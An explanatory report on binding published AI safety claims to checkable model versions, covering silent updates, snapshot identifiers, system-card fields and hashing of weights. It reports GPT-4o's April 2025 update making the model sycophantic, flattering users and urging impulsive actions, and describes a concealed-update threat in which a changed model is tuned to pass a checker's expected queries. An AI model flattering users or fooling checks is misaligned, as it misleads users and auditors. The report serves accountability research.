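# Tying published AI safety claims to a model version that others can check

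## What it takes for a safety claim to refer to one model

AI developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a new model to report its safety tests and safeguards. The safeguards are the filters, refusal training and access limits that keep people from using the model to do harm. Abraham and Bucknall point out in *Silent Updates* (2026) that regulators, researchers and companies that build products on the model increasingly treat the published results as evidence of how it behaves.

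The claims in these documents can be very specific. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also reports that the model wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts and gave harmless answers to 94.67% of a set of harmful requests. Anthropic took each measurement before launch, on one piece of software in one set-up. After launch, the public gets a name, either in a menu or as a string in a program. The name routes a request to a service, and the developer decides what software and set-up that service uses.

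Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast hosted AI models with ordinary software. An entry in the CVE list, the public register of security flaws, lists the affected versions of a program. Auditors of a device's firmware quote the hash of the file they examined, a short string computed from the file that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. Both practices let a later reader work out whether a finding applies to their copy, because the files don't change, though neither practice makes the software safe. A hosted AI model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can alter it between requests.

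### What stands behind a model name

The weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine a model's output. An answer that reaches a user depends on a good deal more than the weights, and the whole of it is the configuration:

- the weights themselves, including the numerical precision at which a host stores them (rounding them to fewer bits saves memory and can change behaviour);
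- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text;
- retrieval, memory and tools, which feed in documents, notes about the user or the results of other programs;
- misuse classifiers and other filters, often separate models that screen requests and answers;
- routing, the rules that decide which model or machine handles a request;
- inference settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words and how much computation it may spend on an answer;
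- the serving software and the hardware.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a deployed AI system into three layers. The model layer is the weights, the system layer includes components such as prompts, filters, retrieval and routing, and the surface layer covers differences between a developer's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. They argue that current governance rules apply mostly to the weights, while many changes after launch happen in the other layers. They call an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see a silent update, even if it changes only a filter and leaves the weights untouched. They found that none of the nine developers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one in the safety documents.

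A developer may also hide a layer on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it described safeguards against using the model to develop competing AI systems. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They would make the model less effective at such work by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a little extra training. Anthropic disclosed that the mechanism existed, but a researcher testing Fable 5 on that kind of work would have had no direct way to know whether a given answer came from the ordinary configuration or the weakened one.

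### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a configuration that changed under a fixed name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new training.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, and it finished the next day. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it edited the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on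 Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

A ChatGPT user could have received the old weights on the Wednesday before the update, the new weights on Saturday, the new weights with a patched prompt early on Monday, and the old weights again on the following Wednesday. The label was GPT-4o throughout. A few users had probably received the new version even earlier, because OpenAI tries out candidate models on a small share of its users before launch. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It described safety tests in system cards for "big new launches", which seems not to have included a change of personality in an existing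 model.

Ristea and Mavroudis observe that users could not tell which version they were talking to. A researcher who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether the findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis also write that the update made earlier evaluations "invalid", which looks too strong. The findings of a sound test of the old version were as true of that version on 26 April as on 20 April. But the researcher could no longer tell anyone which GPT-4o the findings applied to, and the definitions that Ristea and Mavroudis propose describe that problem better than "invalid" does.

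### Bound and unbound claims

Their scheme starts with an *identifier*, which is whatever a claim uses to point to a system, such as a product name, a dated version string or a hash. A *resolution* is the mechanism that leads from an identifier to a configuration, formally a mapping $r$ that gives $\bot$ if there is no such configuration. A *context* $C$ is the range of circumstances in which somebody wants to rely on the claim, such as a period, a country or a group of users. The resolution is stable for an identifier $i$ over $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every observation $c$ in $C$.

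On this definition, stability is a property of all three together. The name "GPT-4o" may well have been stable for one user over the Saturday afternoon, but it was certainly not stable over the week. Git, which most programmers use to store versions of their code, has several kinds of names that differ in how stable they are. A branch name moves to the newest version by design. A tag marks a release and by convention keeps pointing to it, though people can move or delete the tag. A commit hash is computed from the content itself, so it cannot come to refer to anything else. A model alias is like a branch, because the developer can point it to a different version over time. A snapshot is one fixed version that the developer says will not change. Its name is more like a tag than a commit hash, because its stability depends on the developer's word.

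A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier resolves to the same model configuration throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Any other claim is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration that someone tested, but later readers can't reliably get from the identifier to that configuration. A developer can therefore unbind a claim just by retiring the model, because the identifier then no longer resolves.

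Ristea and Mavroudis ask for the same configuration throughout, but they also describe a resolution as failing when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and they do not say how large a difference has to be. Under a strict reading, a security patch to the serving software would break the link between every published result and its model, while a loose reading might allow a new filter to be added without breaking that link.

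A sentence such as "model M refuses to help with nerve agents" asserts both that someone tested a configuration that refused, and that the model this user gets today under the name M is that configuration. Evidence for one assertion is not evidence for the other. A developer can publish a correct hash of a model it tested badly, and so tie a false claim to an identifiable model. In the case of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy specifically. With an exact identifier on every result, users would have known which version the results described, but they would still have learned nothing from those results about its sycophancy.

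### Who needs the link, and what breaks it

Ristea and Mavroudis identify three uses of a safety claim that depend on binding it to one model version. The simplest is repeating a study. One group might report a refusal rate, and another might query the same model name and get a different rate. If the model has not changed, either the original result was wrong or the two groups measured differently. If it may have changed, neither group can rule out that the change caused the difference. The problem is most serious in research on misuse and on mental health, where independent repetition is a central safeguard.

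An audit needs the link to last longer. Auditors may examine a model through a private interface before launch, then want to know whether the public version is the same model and when that changes. If nobody can check, a regulator has to order new audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. Ristea and Mavroudis cite xAI's chatbot, Grok. After reports emerged in late December 2025 that it could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission and a coalition of US state attorneys general took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy.

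A model's refusal rate may differ between the companies that host it, as well as over time. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and many firms host models whose weights are public. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. They also found that the host Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, which it names, while another host, Groq, serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

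Routine changes cause most breaks in the link between a safety claim and a model. Developers retrain models, patch prompts, tighten filters and move traffic between machines. They also try changes on some users before others, or apply different settings in different countries. None of this requires bad faith, and some of it makes the model safer. The other threat is a concealed update, in which the developer changes the configuration and then tunes the new one to match the old one's answers to the questions it expects a checker to ask. It could guess those questions from public benchmarks or its own request logs. Unlimited access to the API would not help the checker. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish this from secretly substituting another model, because the developer can maintain that it is serving the same system as before. They give no documented case of a concealed update, whereas routine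 changes are well documented. Concealed updates still matter when choosing a remedy, because a method that catches routine changes can fail against a developer trying to defeat it.

### One set of weights under two names

Reliably identifying the weights would not be enough to show which model a safety claim refers to. In its system card, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one new model, "sharing identical model weights", so a hash of the weights would be the same for both. Fable is the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

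In the cyber safeguards, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends whatever it flags as cyber-related to a second model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, requests that the system flags go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some answers under the name Fable 5.1 come from different weights. Anthropic published no cyber capability results for Fable because it concluded that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The 245 Firefox exploits came from Mythos, which has the same weights as Fable, but its safeguards were off, so the result does not describe Fable with its safeguards on.

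The system prompt also makes a measurable difference. Anthropic tested the shared weights through the API without a system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, with a nearly final version of the system prompt planned for it. The additional production filters were off in both tests.

| Measure | API, no system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
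| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conduct in long child-safety conversations | 84% | 100% |

The failure rate on the harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47% with no change to the weights. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so many of the failures were mild. Neither column exactly matches what a customer gets, because the production filters were off and the prompt was not yet final.

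Anthropic states in each section which configuration it tested, but the same name can still refer to different configurations within the document. In the introduction, "Mythos 5.1" means the product with some safeguards relaxed for vetted customers. In the cyber capability tests, it means the model with safeguards off, and in the chapter on harmful requests, where the difference matters, it means the model on the API without a system prompt.

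### The proposals

Most schemes for tying safety claims to a hosted model involve enclaves and attestations. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. An attestation is a hardware-signed report of which software, and in some designs which weights, an enclave has loaded.

The proposals aim at a chain of custody that links a published test result to the model now being served, with each link open to checking. The simplest step is for the developer to name an exact version in the system card. It can also publish a hash of the weights as a commitment, a public value that ties it to one secret file so that it cannot later substitute another. To show that the tests ran on that file, it can run them inside an enclave and publish the attestation. It can then serve users from enclaves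 too, so that outsiders can compare their attestations with the one from the tests. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware by proving mathematically that a computation used the committed weights, without revealing them. Outsiders can also question the served model over time and look for changes in its answers, which doesn't require the developer's help. Ristea and Mavroudis favour this last method for research, where drift is the main worry, and attestation for regulators, who may face a developer with a reason to hide a change. Old claims stay testable only if developers preserve retired versions, and someone has to decide which updates are large enough that a claim no longer applies.

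## Naming the tested version in the system card

The easiest of these proposals needs no new technology. The developer states beside each safety result which snapshot it tested and how it configured that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this *snapshot binding*. Their definition requires the safety document to give an identifier that never changes, that outsiders can call through the API, and that refers only to the tested version. "GPT-5" does not qualify, because it names a whole product line.

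A good identifier helps make a claim bound in the sense of Ristea and Mavroudis, but it mostly specifies the weights, so the developer has to describe the rest of the configuration separately.

### What an entry needs

Six fields would cover most of what can differ between the developer's test and somebody else's attempt to repeat it:

- The identifier of the snapshot, spelled exactly as a program would send it to the API.
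- The date of the test, because developers can change filters and routing while the identifier and the weights stay the same.
- The safeguards, and whether they were on or off. On some services this is literally a switch. In November 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek added an optional safety check to its API, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). With the check enabled, the service reviews what goes in and what comes out, and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk.
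- The system prompt, or a note that there was none, since adding one to Claude Fable 5.1 removed most of its failures on harmful requests.
- The inference settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the thinking effort, for which DeepSeek's V4 models accept three levels.
- The hosting service. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to one model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered rule that was nowhere in the logged prompt. On the other route this never happened. The caller had no way to tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had supplied it.

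An entry for an invented model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Refused 962 of 1,000 harmful requests (96.2%) |
| Identifier | `example-large-2026-09-01`, a fixed snapshot |
| Test date | 3 September 2026 |
| Safeguards | Refusal training present; input and output filters on, filter version 14 |
| System prompt | None |
| Inference settings | Temperature 1.0, highest thinking effort, one answer per request |
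| Hosting service | The developer's own API |

Suppose that in December a second tester draws 1,000 requests from the same large pool and gets 930 refusals. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.962 \times 0.038}{1000} + \frac{0.930 \times 0.070}{1000}} \approx 0.010$$

so the gap of 3.2 percentage points is about three standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tester used the same identifier, prompt, settings and host, a few suspects remain. The filters may have moved on from version 14, something else in the serving software may have changed, the two testers may grade answers differently, or the developer may have broken its promise about the weights. With only a product name to go on, the tester would also have to wonder about the snapshot, the prompt and everything else in the table, and would probably give up.

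### Which names stay fixed

A developer can fill in the identifier field with a name that looks exact but refers to different models over time. The clearest case is `deepseek-chat`. DeepSeek records ten upgrades to the model behind that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, which Abraham and Bucknall count as ten releases over nineteen months. The name referred to a revision of DeepSeek-V2 at the start of that period and to V3.2 at the end. The June 2024 upgrade raised the model's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 55% to 71%, and the March 2025 upgrade raised its score on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, from 39.6% to 59.4%. DeepSeek doesn't give a refusal rate in any of the ten entries. In April 2026 it was using the name for an eleventh model, V4-Flash with its thinking mode off, and had scheduled the name to be discontinued on 24 July.

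DeepSeek announced and dated the changes, and its customers got better models without changing their code. But a safety result for "deepseek-chat" that gives no date could refer to any of eleven models.

A version number in a model's name is not much protection against substitution either. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April 2026 under the name `deepseek-v4-flash`. On 31 July it replaced the model behind that name with one that had the same architecture and size but redone post-training. Post-training is the late stage of training that shapes how a model responds, including what it refuses, so redoing it is about the worst change for a safety claim. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google also substituted `gemini-3.8-flash`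 behind the identifier `gemini-3.7-flash` within the five weeks between two rounds of tests, and that Google documented the change.

Anthropic has dropped the dates from its model identifiers but still promises that each identifier refers to a fixed snapshot. Models before the Claude 4.6 generation have a date in the identifier, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and Anthropic promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot. From Claude 4.6 on, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the short form, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, is itself the identifier of one fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new identifier. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these newer names point to the latest version. The mistake is understandable because the older aliases have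 the same format. A system card could prevent it by including the words "fixed snapshot" in the identifier field.

The spelling also varies with the host. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, and Amazon Bedrock adds its own prefix and suffix to Claude identifiers of that generation. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For Command R, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, the gap was about eleven months. An identifier that no longer works on one host may therefore still work on another, which is one more reason to name the host.

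Anthropic discloses that the weights stay fixed for a given identifier but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It also writes that it does not update the "configuration" of an existing identifier, but that word evidently doesn't cover everything that shapes an answer. A refusal rate measured with the classifiers on therefore depends on parts that Anthropic reserves the right to change. A fixed identifier also doesn't guarantee that the named weights produced every answer, because Anthropic sends some flagged requests for Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. Facchini recommends that every API response identify the model version that generated it, which would help users detect these substitutions.

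### How far behaviour moved under fixed names

Facchini's main experiment gives some idea of how much can change while the identifier stays the same. Language models from five providers played the role of a venture capital fund. Given a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, they decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in name and university, so any difference in the amount invested reflected the founder's apparent gender, origin or education. Each run took 5,400 API calls.

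Of the four models in the first round, only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, a dated OpenAI snapshot, was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini tested it on 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026. Both times, it gave more to founders from elite universities. The gap was 16,950 euros (0.47 standard deviations) in 2025 and 12,966 euros (0.37 standard deviations) in 2026. A joint test of nine such comparisons between groups of founders found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005).

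The evidence for the individual changes is weaker. For example, the penalty for a Chinese university compared with an American one shrank from 0.24 to 0.10 standard deviations, but this change is not significant once the analysis corrects for the nine comparisons and allows for there being only 36 founder names. Ordinary variation between runs is also hard to rule out, because there was only one run on each date. Facchini interprets the result as *version drift*, meaning that the provider still serves the same model but delivers it differently. That may well be right, but an unannounced change to the weights would also fit the measurements, and an outsider can't tell which occurred.

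Anthropic's dateless identifier did no better over a much shorter time. Between 14 September and 18 October 2026, the elite premium of `claude-fable-5-1` rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and this change survived correction. Facchini had used the same sampling settings both times. In October, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took only 18, and the amounts that the model awarded for otherwise identical cases varied much more than in September. A change in the serving infrastructure would explain these differences. Anthropic names infrastructure updates as the most likely cause of unexpected differences under a stable identifier, and expects such differences to be minor. Whether 0.17 standard deviations is minor depends on the claim somebody wants to make. The claim that this model favours founders from elite universities was true in both months,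 and in all sixteen of Facchini's runs on that pitch, but a claim about the size of the bias was out of date in five weeks.

These results measure bias in one artificial task, and refusal rates could be more or less stable. They still show why the entry should include the test date even when the snapshot is fixed. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, but these results don't support assuming that a measurement will hold that long.

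### What developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured current practice with their Silent Updates Scorecard. It has 29 questions for developers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and four more for companies that host other developers' models. They applied it to nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, which outsiders can see.

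One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores, but did not score the developers separately, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The evidence has more than 270 entries, each with a source, an access date and a verbatim passage. The argument rests mostly on questions where every developer scored zero, so the two sensibly looked for counterexamples before accepting those results.

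| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that fixes one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots that aliases currently refer to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact tested snapshot, named in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
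| The exact snapshot behind the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A public way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish test results for their models, and all of them have version names, but they don't publish the two together. The row on chatbots covers only seven developers because Cohere and AI21 have no comparable consumer product. The row matters because a chatbot and an API can run different models under one family name. On 31 July 2026, for instance, DeepSeek updated the V4-Flash API but not its app or website. DeepSeek announced this, but tests of the app and the API that August would still have been tests of different models.

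The changelogs have a similar gap. Eight developers keep one, mostly to record launches and prices, and two explicitly flag changes that bear on safety. Item C2 asks whether the changelog describes changes in the behaviour of existing models. Abraham and Bucknall give the result as both "four of nine" and "3/9" in the same sentence. Either figure is a minority of developers, but the evidence audit missed the inconsistency, which is a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two between developers.

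The overall ranking calls for the same caution. OpenAI had the highest total, with 23 of 37 points, but Cohere scored slightly higher as a percentage, with 22 of a possible 35. Meta came last with 8 points, but parts of its API were behind a waiting list during the study, so restricted access may partly explain its low score.

The zero for matching a response to an evaluation, which looks like the most damning figure in the table, depends on how one reads the criterion. In their definitions, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can *map* an API response to the evaluation that describes the served snapshot. In their analysis, they ask whether an outsider can *verify* that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the developer tested. A developer can make the mapping possible by writing the right string in the right document, but this doesn't allow verification,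 because the model name in an API response, and the system fingerprint that some APIs return, also come from the developer. At least one developer seems to come close to meeting the mapping criterion, as the Opus 4.7 card below suggests, but no system card could meet the verification criterion without a hash or other technical evidence behind it.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion from a review of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 met its full criterion for a chain of custody, which includes a versioned name for the tested model, a version identifier visible in the API, and a clear account of when a change leads to new tests or narrows an earlier claim. The last requirement goes beyond naming, so a developer could name its snapshots perfectly and still fail. The paper also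 reports four probes of live services. This paper and the Scorecard should probably not count as independent confirmation of each other, because their questions and vocabulary are so similar, including the terms "silent updates" and "chain of custody", and they presumably drew on many of the same public documents.

### Reading two system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long and gives safety scores by category for several variants of the model, but an auditor would have trouble checking those scores. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. It does not specify which of the dated snapshots in the API, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, OpenAI evaluated. The auditor could make a decent guess from the date. But if the auditor's score came out lower, the reason may be that they tested a different snapshot, and they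 couldn't rule that out from the public documents.

The auditor would also like to know which rules applied at the time. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and aren't tied to particular snapshots, and Abraham and Bucknall found the same at all nine developers. A policy can change after launch, so an answer it once allowed may no longer be acceptable.

An auditor can verify considerably more about Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic states in the system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and under its naming scheme `claude-opus-4-7` can only refer to that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall therefore give Anthropic the point for naming the tested version, which no other developer gets. They call it a partial pass because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest from several internal snapshots, including variants with the safeguards removed.

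Reporting the highest score among several snapshots is reasonable if the aim is caution. Suppose Anthropic tests snapshots with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and reports $\max(s_1, \dots, s_k)$. If the released snapshot is among them, its score can't be higher than the reported one, which gives readers a ceiling to compare with a danger threshold. This ceiling is guaranteed only if the released snapshot was tested, since later training could push its score above all the earlier ones.

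A maximum score across several snapshots is nearly useless to someone who wants to repeat the test. If the reported score is 60% and the released model gets 45%, the model may have changed since launch, or it may always have scored 45% while an unreleased snapshot scored 60%. The developer can fix this by adding one line with the released snapshot's score and stating which snapshot produced each score.

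### Results with the safeguards off

Developers test a model with safeguards off to find out what it could do for someone who got past them, and with safeguards on to find out what an ordinary user can get from it. If the card doesn't make clear whether safeguards were on, readers may take a result such as Mythos 5.1's Firefox exploits for a description of the public product. They may also take a high refusal rate with every filter running as reassurance about what a thief who copied the weights could do.

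"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer switched off the separate filters that screen requests and answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. It can also mean that the developer tested a variant without the refusal training, which normally has different weights. The result then belongs to a model that the public never receives, even though it appears in the card under the public model's name. The developer should therefore state in the entry which safeguards were off and whether the weights were those of the released snapshot.

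These results also show a limit to requiring that outsiders be able to call the tested version. A developer has good reason not to sell public access to a model without safeguards. It can still give the variant a fixed private name, so that an auditor with special access knows which one to ask for and readers don't mistake results from two variants in the same card for results from one.

The Fable 5.1 card, which came out after the documents Abraham and Bucknall collected for the Scorecard, has this problem with the name "Mythos 5.1". Readers can work out which set-up each number refers to by going through the chapters in order, but not from a quoted figure alone, which is how most people encounter a system card. Putting the fields in the same table as the result would fix this.

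### Cost and adoption

Naming the tested version takes little extra work, since a developer must already choose a snapshot, a prompt and inference settings to run an evaluation. Some developers publish these details for capability evaluations. DeepSeek's notes to its V4-Flash benchmarks, for example, list the testing software, the thinking effort, the temperature and another sampling setting. Of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the others leave this out of their documentation by choice, not for technical reasons. They also note that the host Replicate already identifies its deployments by hash.

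Time is a more serious problem. If every result has to come from the released snapshot, a developer must freeze the model before testing it and test again after any late change to the weights. This is manageable for automated tests. Facchini's 5,400 calls to Claude in October took 66 minutes. Studies with human experts can take far longer, and it would be unreasonable to make a developer repeat them after every small round of training. The developer could run them on an earlier snapshot and say so. The claim would be weaker, but readers would know what had been tested.

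Fixed names are also less convenient than aliases, because customers who use a snapshot don't get improvements automatically and have to switch when the developer retires it. Developers can offer both and publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to, but only two of the nine did. Some may also worry that describing their filters would help attackers. A version number such as the "14" in the sample entry reveals very little, and readers can still use it to see that the filters have changed.

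The six fields would fit naturally in a reporting standard. The two closest proposals, both from 2025, are STREAM, which standardises how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones, and Audit Cards, which set out the context and methods that evaluators should report. Abraham and Bucknall present their work as extending both by asking whether a reader can still connect the report to the deployed system later. Conferences could put similar pressure on academic researchers. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper, argues that authors whose main claims rely on a hosted model should have to submit a small set of behavioural checks and a machine-readable record of where their results came from.

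Abraham and Bucknall found that only Anthropic named the tested snapshot, and only in part. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI used family or variant names in the cards examined, which included those for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1. These are all older models, and most of the paper's citations to current documents date from May 2026. Because a developer could fix the omission in its next card without changing anything else, the finding describes practice up to spring 2026 better than it does later practice. Anthropic was still using fixed dateless identifiers in November, when its newest models were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

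Even a perfect entry is of little use to people who aren't allowed to repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere, which does well on their Scorecard, bans it outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall count as restrictions because they could plausibly cover benchmarking. That is a strict way to count, but Anthropic did cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics, who would have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period.

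## Publishing a hash of the model weights

The name `claude-opus-4-7` refers to one set of weights because Anthropic promises that it will. A hash depends less on promises because the developer computes it from the weights, and anyone who has the file can repeat the computation and compare the results. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. Much of the difficulty with this proposal is that hardly anyone outside the developer has the file for a closed model.

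### From a folder of files to one signed string

A large model is stored as a folder of files. Most are shards, which are pieces of the weights, and the rest hold settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into the units the model reads. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model library Hugging Face recommends shards of about 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, or about a hundred shards of the recommended size.

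Four shards $s_1, \dots, s_4$ are enough to show the procedure:

1. Hash each shard, $h_i = H(s_i)$. With SHA-256 the result is always 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however large the shard.
2. Join the hashes in pairs, end to end, and hash each pair: $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4)$.
3. Hash the two results together to get the root, $r = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$.
4. Sign a statement that contains $r$ and the snapshot's identifier, and publish it.
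5. Enter the signature in a public append-only log, to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any.

Cryptographers call the structure in the first three steps a Merkle tree. If someone changes one bit of $s_3$, then $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $r$ all change, while $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ stay the same, so comparing hashes from the root down locates the altered shard. An auditor who has only $s_3$ can also check that it belongs to the published model. The developer supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and the auditor computes $h_3$ from the file and works up to the root. With a hundred shards, this takes at most seven supplied hashes, or 224 bytes.

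Current signing tools have a flatter structure. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a manifest that lists the hash of every file. One signature covers the list, and other documents can cite the list's root hash as a single string. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately. Signing every file on its own would be worse because, as Red Hat points out, people could then mix validly signed files that don't belong together. Red Hat also shows that deleting the settings file from a small IBM model after signing makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact.

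A signature ties the hash to whoever vouches for it. With the free service Sigstore, the signer logs in with an ordinary account and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in its log and returns proof that it is there. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log helps a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name. This works only if someone reads the log. A company can still sign two models and send them to different people, so Google goes too far in claiming that the log ensures all users get the same model. Both signatures will, however, be in the log for anyone who looks.

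The date is probably the most useful part of the log entry for a safety claim. A developer that logged its hash on 3 September can't later present weights from October as the ones it tested.

### How long hashing takes

The time is the size of the file divided by the throughput. At 1 GB per second, 2 TB takes 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. An early benchmark by Sigstore gives some measured speeds for signing Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model:

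| Machine and method | Time for 14 GB | Throughput | At that rate, 2 TB takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2.1 s | 6.7 GB/s | 5 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, tree hash | 12.2 s | 1.15 GB/s | 29 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, tree hash | 124 s | 0.11 GB/s | 4.9 hours |

Sigstore ran each test only once. The times include signing, so they slightly overstate how long hashing takes. But the larger machine had 200 GB of memory, enough to hold all of Falcon-7B, whereas 2 TB of weights would have to be read from disks or over a network, which may well limit the speed. Half an hour on a decent server seems a fair guess for hashing 2 TB, and a developer would need to hash each file once.

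### Open weights

If the weights are public, anyone can download them, compute the hash and compare it with the published one. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that an answer came from a particular model, relies on this. A registry publishes a commitment to the weights and a hash of the other constants in the computation. Users don't have to trust the registry, because they can recompute both from the public files and the published program that rounds the weights.

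People who test open models can therefore tie a result to exact weights now by printing the hash beside it. CoSAI would put the result inside the signed statement. Its scheme lets a signer attest to a model's properties, such as a benchmark score, as well as to a file's integrity and origin. A developer could sign the statement that the weights with hash $r$ refused 962 of 1,000 harmful requests, and an auditor could sign a different figure for the same $r$ without asking the developer. The signatures establish who made each claim and which weights it describes, but not whether it is true. If a claim is false, CoSAI's answer is that people can stop trusting whoever signed it.

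Readers can hash only a file they have, so someone who uses an open model through a hosting company can't hash the copy on the company's machines.

### Closed weights

When a developer publishes the hash of a closed model, outsiders can't tell it from a random string. The hash is a commitment, and its value depends on someone seeing the weights file later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) says a commitment should be *binding*, meaning that the developer can't feasibly produce two different models that match the same commitment, and *hiding*, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the model.

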